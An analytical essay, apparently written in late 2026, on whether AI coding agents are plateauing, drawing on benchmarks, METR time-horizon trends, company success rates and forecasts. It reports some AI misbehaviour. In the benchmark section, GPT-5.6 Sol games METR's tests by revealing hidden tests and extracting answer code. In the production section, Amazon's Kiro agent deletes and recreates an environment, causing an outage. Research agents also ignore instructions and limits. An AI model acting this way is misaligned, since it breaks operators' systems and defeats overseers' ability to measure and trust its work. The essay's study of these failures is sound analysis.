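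Limits on permissions can prevent such damage without anyone having to foresee the failure, which makes them unusually effective against a long tail of rare failures. An agent without permission to delete the company's data can't delete it, whether it misreads an instruction, makes a false assumption or tries to cheat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an incident in which an agent had access to both a database and the data needed to restore it, and points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't restrict what an agent can do. It recommends keeping the means of recovery where the agent can't damage them. However, limiting an agent's permissions also limits the jobs it can do.

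Staged release limits the damage from faults that get past every check. A company gives a new version to a small group of users first, watches for trouble, and returns to the old version if necessary. If each of 10,000 users in the first group uses the new version once, a fault that affects one use in 1,000 will almost certainly appear. A fault that affects one use in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing, so the company will probably release it to everyone. A fault that rare would harm few people, unless a single occurrence is a disaster. Returning to the old version can't recall leaked data or undo a payment.

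### What human review costs

Human reviewers can notice when a program passes its tests but does the wrong thing, and maintainers reject some of this code. But reviewers often disagree. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118.

Reviewers also find fewer faults per hour as agents improve. If 10% of the work is wrong and each review takes half an hour, a perfect reviewer finds one fault every five hours on average. After a verifier has cut the wrong share to 1.1%, finding one takes about 45 hours. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate multiplies that time by ten, and it is hard to stay attentive when nearly everything is fine. Companies can save time by sending only risky changes to a person, but somebody then has to decide which changes are risky. *Engineering Reliable Coding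 Agents* adds that a review prevents harm only if a rejection blocks the change. In some systems, the software records the reviewer's objection but lets the change go ahead.

### Does software have an advantage because it can be checked first?

Software is easier to check before use than most things. A company can run each version of a program thousands of times on a copy of its data and release only one that passes. A test for a newly found fault also keeps working after the company switches to a better model. On this argument, an agent can be dependable despite having many kinds of rare failure, because very few of the failures reach a user.

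The usual reply is that specifications and tests miss rare cases too. Somebody has to think of the unusual password or the leap year before writing a test for it, and often nobody has decided what the program should do in such a case. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 patches that had passed their benchmark's tests. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 of them behaved differently from the official solution on some input. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

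More checks don't help much if they all miss the same errors. Two independent verifiers that each pass 10% of wrong work would together pass only 1%. But a model that misinterprets a request may write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong result. If 5% of wrong work comes from a misinterpretation that every verifier shares, then $f$, the share of wrong work that passes, can't fall below 0.05 however many verifiers the company adds. An agent that is right 90% of the time would then still get about one in every 180 delivered jobs wrong.

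The advantage is greatest when a program's correct behaviour is already known. If an agent translates a program into another language or makes it faster, the old version shows the correct output for any input, and a computer can compare the two versions millions of times. A new feature has no old version, so the check depends on what somebody thought to ask for. Agents could therefore become dependable without human review much sooner for translating or speeding up programs than for adding features. Even for new features, companies can improve their checks a great deal before the rarest cases become the main obstacle, because ordinary tests miss so many errors.

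## How often do the tools succeed in real work?

A benchmark needs clear instructions and a way to grade the result, and real jobs often have neither. A manager may describe a task vaguely, change her mind halfway through, or want something whose value nobody can judge for weeks. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents succeed on jobs that the companies' own staff give them. The rates are well below what benchmark scores suggest, though some of the difference comes from how success is counted in each case.

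### OpenAI's own researchers

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's November 18, 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In March, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines rates from the report with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

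| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Three of the four lowest rates are for building software, which doesn't fit the view that programming is what agents do best.

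OpenAI uses an AI agent to estimate these rates. Its earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains the basic method. The agent looks for evidence of how each task turned out and classifies the task as a success or a failure. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would have taken. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain and any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for November, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

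Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make the reported success rate far too high or too low. If a classifier could settle 600 of 1,000 tasks and counted 276 of those as successes, the reported rate would be 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on what happened in the other 400. The classifier's mistakes can also distort the rate. In Rahman and colleagues' test of models as judges, GPT-5.5 rejected 55% of good software runs, and a classifier that strict would score a perfect agent at 45%. OpenAI's classifier probably does better, because it counts only tasks whose outcome it can establish.

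The November figures also leave out successes that needed help. In the September report, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that were still true in October, agents would have completed 35% of such tasks alone and at least another 35% with some human help. Interns work under direction, so this may explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

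The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. At the rates in the table, a researcher who gave agents one monitoring job for every four jobs of inference code would see them succeed 36% of the time. If she switched to equal numbers of each, the success rate would rise to 52% with no change in the agents. But the September report describes researchers handing over higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within each length band got harder, the agents improved by more than the figures show.

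Taken at face value, the October success rates are twice or nearly three times those of March, which is evidence against a plateau in ability. Progress looks slower when measured in nines. On two-to-four-hour tasks the failure rate fell from 77% to 54%, a gain of about 0.15 nines in seven months. At that pace a full nine would take nearly four years, though we have no particular reason to expect the pace to stay constant. Results from an agent that fails on half its tasks also give little evidence about the step from 99% to 99.9%.

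Failures don't seem to deter OpenAI's researchers from using agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% from September. The Rundown AI reports that researchers ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, an elevenfold increase. When researchers were asked what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. An agent that fails half the time can be well worth using if attempts are cheap and the user is an expert who notices failures. Noticing them is not always easy even for these researchers, since TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

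### Google's chart and Naam's sixteen minutes

Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, but it covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that agents have automated some components of AI research and development but that humans remain involved, and finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

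Naam used both companies' data to estimate an 80% time horizon for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. He compared these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index, so a newer model's score gives a rough idea of its horizon. The estimates based on the index were nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the figures for real work.

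Part of the discrepancy could come from that extrapolation. The latest model in Naam's version of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, has an 80% horizon of four hours, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. This comparison avoids the index, but it compares one company's model with work done at another company.

Naam's own figures depend on how success varies with task length. A half-life curve doesn't fit OpenAI's data, because it implies that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Agents completed 46% of tasks in one band, so the curve predicts 21% in the band twice as long, but they completed 35%. Other curves can fit both October figures and still give different results for shorter tasks. The table shows the 80% horizon under four assumptions, using the bands' geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the task lengths. The last two rows exclude hopeless tasks,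 which are so vague or impossible that no agent could succeed.

| Curve through OpenAI's October figures | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Weibull, no hopeless tasks | 10 minutes |
| Log-logistic, no hopeless tasks | 16 minutes |
| Log-logistic, 10% hopeless | 26 minutes |
| Log-logistic, 20% hopeless | 44 minutes |

Vague requests have such a large effect because an 80% target leaves little room for failure. If a fifth of all requests were impossible to fulfil, an agent would have to succeed at all the others to reach 80%. Naam had already raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, and he found that the uncertainty didn't change his overall conclusions much. The match between his 16 minutes and the second row is a coincidence, since that row makes no such allowance. He also had more data than these two points, because OpenAI's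 charts cover several lengths of task.

Expertise matters more. METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. The gap between maintainers and a contractor on METR's comment-writing task was even wider. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the company's code well, a task it puts at 16 minutes might count as up to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale.

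Naam points out that even a tenfold gap in expertise would leave much of the difference unexplained. That is true of expertise alone, but the correction for expertise multiplies with the correction for hopeless tasks. Under the generous assumptions of 20% hopeless tasks and a tenfold gap, the horizon at OpenAI would be more than seven hours on METR's scale, close to the benchmark estimate. With 10% hopeless tasks and a threefold gap, it would be about 80 minutes, roughly a seventh of the estimate. Agents are therefore probably less capable in real work than benchmarks imply, but how much less depends on the share of hopeless tasks and the size of the expertise gap, and neither company has publicly measured these.

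Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. The choice of 80% could explain some of that. In log-logistic curves through the March and October figures, the 50% horizon rises 160%, from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. The October curve is flatter because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks. A flatter curve shortens the 80% horizon, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, even if agents do no worse on short tasks. Still, such slow improvement on short jobs, if real, is what the long-tail argument predicts, since the failures that remain on easy tasks should mostly be unusual cases.

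### Work that a client or maintainer would accept

The companies' data come from people who chose what to delegate, whereas the Remote Labor Index gives every agent the same jobs. According to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, the index contains 240 real freelance commissions, each with the original brief, the necessary files and the finished product that the client accepted. An agent gets the brief and the files, and evaluators decide whether its work meets the standard.

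When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.25% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 21.25%. With that many projects, the margin of error on the highest score is about six percentage points, far too small to explain the rise.

This is good evidence against a capability plateau over that year, and in some ways a better test than OpenAI's, because the jobs stayed the same while the agents changed. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, because the commissions include design and other work besides programming, and an agent may fail because it can't judge how a picture looks. The index also doesn't test whether agents can find out what a client wants, which they may find hard. They are given a finished brief with all the right files attached, which often takes several conversations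 to produce.

In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the bug fixes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests (study linked in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). At that rate, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce a fix that maintainers accept about 40% of the time.

Maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. Such faults make later changes harder but don't break anything today. Maintainers also disagree with one another. In practice, a rejection often comes with comments that an agent can use to try again. The result does show that test scores overstate how much finished work agents deliver in one attempt, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that many successes needed a person's help.

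### Work without a clear right answer

Agents do worst when even an expert can't say in advance what a good result would look like. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents tried to answer the main research questions of two unpublished papers. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both.

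The researchers spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs. Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an automated reviewer criticised the work, they added caveats instead of fixing the problems. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, although the agents could see how much was left and had been told to use it. They also ignored explicit limits on the paper's length.

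Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But METR found a similar weakness in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

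The long-tail argument doesn't describe these failures well, because they weren't rare and both research agents went wrong in much the same ways. The failures seem to come from a missing ability, which is difficult to train because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. This may matter less for ordinary programming than for research. But somebody still has to decide what a program should do and judge whether its design will hold up, and agents could remain poor at both while their code gets steadily more reliable.

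### Do the tools make programmers faster?

Success rates don't show whether a tool saves time. A tool can save time despite frequent failures if they are easy to spot and discard, but it can waste time even when it usually succeeds if checking its work takes longer than doing the job by hand. METR has therefore run trials that measure time directly.

The first study ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR decided at random when they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they used it. The result got a lot of attention, but the tools predate most of the progress described here, and the developers knew their code so well that they had little to gain from help.

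Even for its time, the METR study provided little evidence about programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the website LessWrong, estimates the results repeated trials might have produced if they varied as much as trials in medicine and economics do. Its estimates range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, with a probability of between 66% and 79% that the average effect was a slowdown.

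METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. METR also reports that some participants withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up.

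Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long by hand, AI saves her a quarter of her time. But if she keeps the tasks AI speeds up out of the trial because she might have to do them by hand, the trial will show no time saved.

Some participants also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define. Becker and colleagues therefore call the data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. METR nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true gain is probably larger than the one measured in the raw data. The evidence for a speedup is fairly convincing, because the main known bias hides gains. The refusals also support it, since people who turn down paid work rather than go without a tool presumably find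 it useful, though they could be wrong about how much time it saves.

Asking people directly produces higher numbers. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this effect. It also distinguishes speed on the tasks people used to do, speed on the tasks they do now, and the value of the result. For example, a programmer can build ten small tools ten times as fast as she could by hand, but be hardly more valuable to her employer if she would never have built them by hand.

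The newest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

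This measures how much a better model adds over Opus 4.6. The study is a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is an extremely easy goal to check, so the gain may be much smaller on work that needs judgment. But in a randomised comparison, people reached the same result faster with a newer model, which is hard to explain if the tools had stopped becoming more useful.

Companies' own figures often cover only the quantity of output. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that Uber's heaviest AI users submit 52% more code changes than its other developers. Uber didn't report the quality of those changes, and developers who take to new tools quickly may already have been more productive.

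### Failures in production

Time saved in writing code can be lost after the code is released. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to calculate costs. According to the Financial Times, as quoted by Orosz, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Orosz suspects an engineer had given Kiro overly broad permissions. If so, tighter limits would have prevented the damage.

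In March 2026, Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a run of outages, and the briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. In response, Amazon now requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for any change they make with AI. In this case, unreliable output did hold back use of the tools, at least for a time.

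A more ordinary fault appeared on the website of Anthropic's Claude. If a user began typing as soon as the page opened, the text box reset about a second later and erased the first words. Orosz ran into this regularly and complained in public, and Anthropic fixed it within three days. He assumes that Claude wrote much of the site, because it writes most of the company's code, but that doesn't establish that Claude caused the bug. In the models of failure discovery, developers notice common faults quickly. This fault could occur on any visit, yet Anthropic fixed it only after a public complaint.

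Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such cases, because the reports omit how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble. If AI helps with 80% of a company's changes, about 80% of the outages that changes cause will involve AI, even if AI-assisted code is as safe as code that people write alone.

A company that ships twice as many changes has to halve the share that cause outages to keep the number of outages the same. At Anthropic, daily code per engineer has grown more than 45-fold since 2024. To keep the number of serious faults per engineer from rising, the fault rate per line has to fall by the same factor, a gain of about 1.7 nines of reliability in two years. Agents could therefore become much more reliable by any benchmark and still leave users with as many broken programs as before.

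## How well have forecasts from trends held up?

Arguments about a plateau often center on whether the trend in METR's plot of leading models' time horizons against their release dates will continue or slow. We can now compare several dated predictions with what happened. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, but the slowdown some expected hasn't appeared so far.

### Fitting the line

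To forecast from a trend, a researcher fits a curve to past models and reads future values off it. METR's curve is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log_2 h(t) = a + \frac{t}{D}$$

Here $h$ is the horizon of a model released at time $t$, $D$ is the doubling time and $a$ sets the overall level. Researchers can test the line by waiting for new models and seeing how far they land from it. To avoid the wait, they can fit the line to the older models only and check it against the newer ones.

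A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. METR also tried a linear trend, in which horizons grow by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic trend, in which they reach infinity on a particular date. METR reports that the exponential trend fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either.

A plateau would call for a different shape. If horizons are heading for a ceiling $K$, a natural candidate is the S-shaped logistic curve:

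$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

The horizon reaches half the ceiling at time $t_0$, and $r$ sets how fast it grows early on. Long before $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is practically identical to the exponential $Ke^{r(t-t_0)}$. The logistic curve is lower than that exponential by a fraction of exactly $h/K$, the share of the ceiling already reached.

Suppose that horizons follow a logistic curve that doubles every four months at first and can never exceed 100 hours. At a horizon of one hour, the curve is 1% below an exponential with the same initial growth. At 12 hours it is 12% below, a gap nobody could detect, since the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom. Less than a year later, the horizon would be 50 hours, and the exponential forecast would be 100. After one more year, the horizon would be about 89 hours,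 and the forecast would be 800.

A trend that fits past models well therefore can't rule out a plateau, even a fairly close one. METR calls the logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it also warns that small differences in early data can imply very different ceilings. The data can rule out only ceilings close to the horizons models have already reached.

### A doubling time that depends on the starting date

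In March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, the suite of 228 tasks, and recalculated the trend. The last column of the table shows the 50% horizon that each of the newer rates would give at the end of 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
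|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 22 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 45 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 120 hours |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. In the other rows, some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. On the larger suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper without any new model. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

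The trend line's starting date affects the doubling time more than the task suite does. Even on the original tasks, the doubling time drops from 196 days to 109 if the line starts in 2024. That could be a real acceleration, but a forecaster who picks the starting date after looking at the graph can easily mistake a lucky run of models for a new trend. METR gives no uncertainty interval for the post-2024 rates. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 4 at the slowest rate in the table and 17 at the fastest, so the choice of starting date can matter more than anything else in the forecast.

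### The suite runs out of hard tasks

The next models solved too many of the suite's tasks for METR to measure their horizons precisely. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The estimate of its horizon, about 12 hours, therefore had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

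That estimate was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that nobody could tell whether the increase was real acceleration or a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein said on Twitter that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the measurable range, roughly 16 hours, fasterplease reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours at the same time, so the graph could no longer show whether progress was plateauing or accelerating beyond that point.

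Cheating made the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on which runs it counted as cheating and how it scored them. Adding longer tasks doesn't solve this problem, because a long task with a weak verifier gives an agent more time to find the weakness.

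### Longer and vaguer tasks

METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is between the post-2023 and post-2024 rates from January, so the additional ten months of models show no bend in the trend.

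The results are weaker on tasks that require judgment and give no quick feedback. The useless test designs and poor scoring of philosophical arguments described earlier come from this update. Even so, Newsroom America reports that METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

That is a single step from one verbal grade to another, so no one can fit a doubling time to it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. A computer can grade thousands of programming runs overnight, but an expert has to read every proposed evaluation, and experts may disagree. The evidence against a plateau is therefore strongest for the work that is easiest to train on, and a plateau in judgment could go unnoticed for much longer than one in code.

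### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would have on METR's tasks at the end of the year. The long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. Her 80th percentile was below the horizon that the middle rate in the table implies, so she gave most of the weight to the slowest rate.

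Opus 4.6 was released three weeks later, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 12 hours in February to about 96 by the end of December, so her revised guess looks much better than her first. The old task suite can't show which guess is right, because its measurements become unreliable well below either figure.

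Cotra also doubts that horizons of several weeks will mean much. A team would often split up a month of software work, but several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on the one before. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep projects of any size moving, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no knowledge of the whole might itself take two months. Still, the possibility is a reason the line might bend upwards.

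### AI 2027 and the apparent plateau of 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, went further than METR's trend by assuming that horizons would grow faster than exponentially. Its curve put the 80% horizon at about four hours at the end of 2025, according to a reader's reply to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The reader couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that by December, and none did. Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The curve was about nine times too high, or slightly more than three doublings.

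At that point the 80% horizon seemed to have plateaued, having risen only from 20 minutes with OpenAI's o3 to 27 with Opus 4.5 while the 50% horizon tripled. A believer in the long tail could reasonably have concluded that agents were learning harder tasks without becoming dependable on easier ones. The 80% horizon then rose to about 70 minutes with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and to four hours with Mythos Preview that spring.

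Part of the jump may come from METR's change of task suite, and a few failures on easy tasks can shift an 80% horizon a lot. But a claim in December 2025 that reliability had plateaued would have looked wrong by May. The *AI 2027* curve reached four hours four or five months too early, and it had climbed further by the time the measured horizon got there.

### Forecasts revised down, then up

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has revised his views in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, possibly with a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 before that, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical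 rate.

He was partly reacting to measurement error. GPT-5's measured horizon on the larger suite was 3 hours 34 minutes, so it fell short of eight hours by a factor of 2.2, not 3.5. For 2026, he expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

In February 2026, a forecaster made the best argument for a coming slowdown. Laboratories had sped up progress in 2024 and 2025 by putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, which had started as a small part of their training budgets. Multiplying a small part by ten adds little to the total, but once reinforcement learning makes up much of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. By this argument, progress should have begun to slow in 2026 and returned to seven-month doublings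 in 2027.

A doubling time of 3.6 months in November counts against the first half of that forecast, but the second half is still open. The argument may also be sound, if other improvements are making up for what reinforcement learning no longer adds. Even if growth returned fully to the old rate, the gains from the fast years would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

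In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, and all its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that could take over AI research, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, had thought an acceleration like the one that occurred was only about 4% likely. thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

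Nobody can score these dates yet. The forecasters say a single METR report influenced them most, so their new dates depend heavily on how reliable that report is.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and published its conclusions on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

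If five points still correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, on both the index and Anthropic's version of it, then a rise 1.9 times as fast means the horizon doubles in about half the time.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Staff who answered informal polls said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

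METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data that would hold back progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones. This is the most direct evidence against a capability plateau in the near future, because METR saw the inputs as well as the results. METR is tentative about this conclusion, since its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

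Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

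The published estimate has weaknesses too. The index consists of easily verified tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends heavily on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. An earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7. thezvi concedes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate.

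Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This doesn't strictly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the cause. Better models could keep the acceleration going if AI's own contribution drives it, but if money drives it, it will fade when spending stops growing so fast.

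### What the critics of the graph dispute

METR scored the tasks behind its original graph for "messiness", a set of features meant to capture some of the differences between those tasks and hard real-world work. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, and that the graph would then have had far less influence.

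METR accepts most of the facts behind this criticism. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and reports that agents do worse on messy tasks and much worse when people judge their output as a whole. It defends its growth trend by pointing to similar exponential trends it found in other fields, which started from very different levels.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, wrote a broader early critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*. It grants that some of METR's analysis makes sense, but warns that an intriguing graph doesn't necessarily mean very much. The vertical axis is an obvious possible weakness, because it measures tasks by human working time, which is only a rough guide to what agents find difficult. METR responds that the graph is about software tasks, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ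 by several orders of magnitude.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. METR treats each task's time as exactly known and ignores people who failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

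If every human time is too short by the same factor, all the horizons shift together, which changes $a$ in the trend line's formula but not the doubling time, $D$. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which public data can't test. In that case, the long tasks are longer than they appear, and growth has been faster than METR thinks.

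The critics therefore have a good case that the numbers on the axis are a poor guide to what an agent can do in an office. Their case against the trend is weaker. Their objection would also count against the trend if agents were improving more slowly at messy work than at clean work, and the workplace data give some reason to suspect that they are.

### Turning a 33-fold gap into months

Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI is about five doublings, since $2^5 = 32$. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be 18 months behind benchmarks, and agents at OpenAI would reach today's benchmark estimate of nearly nine hours by the middle of 2028.

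This holds only if both horizons grow at the same rate. If the workplace horizon doubles every 7.2 months, agents need three years to reach today's benchmark horizon in the workplace. The benchmark horizon keeps growing in the meantime, and after 18 months the gap widens to about 190-fold.

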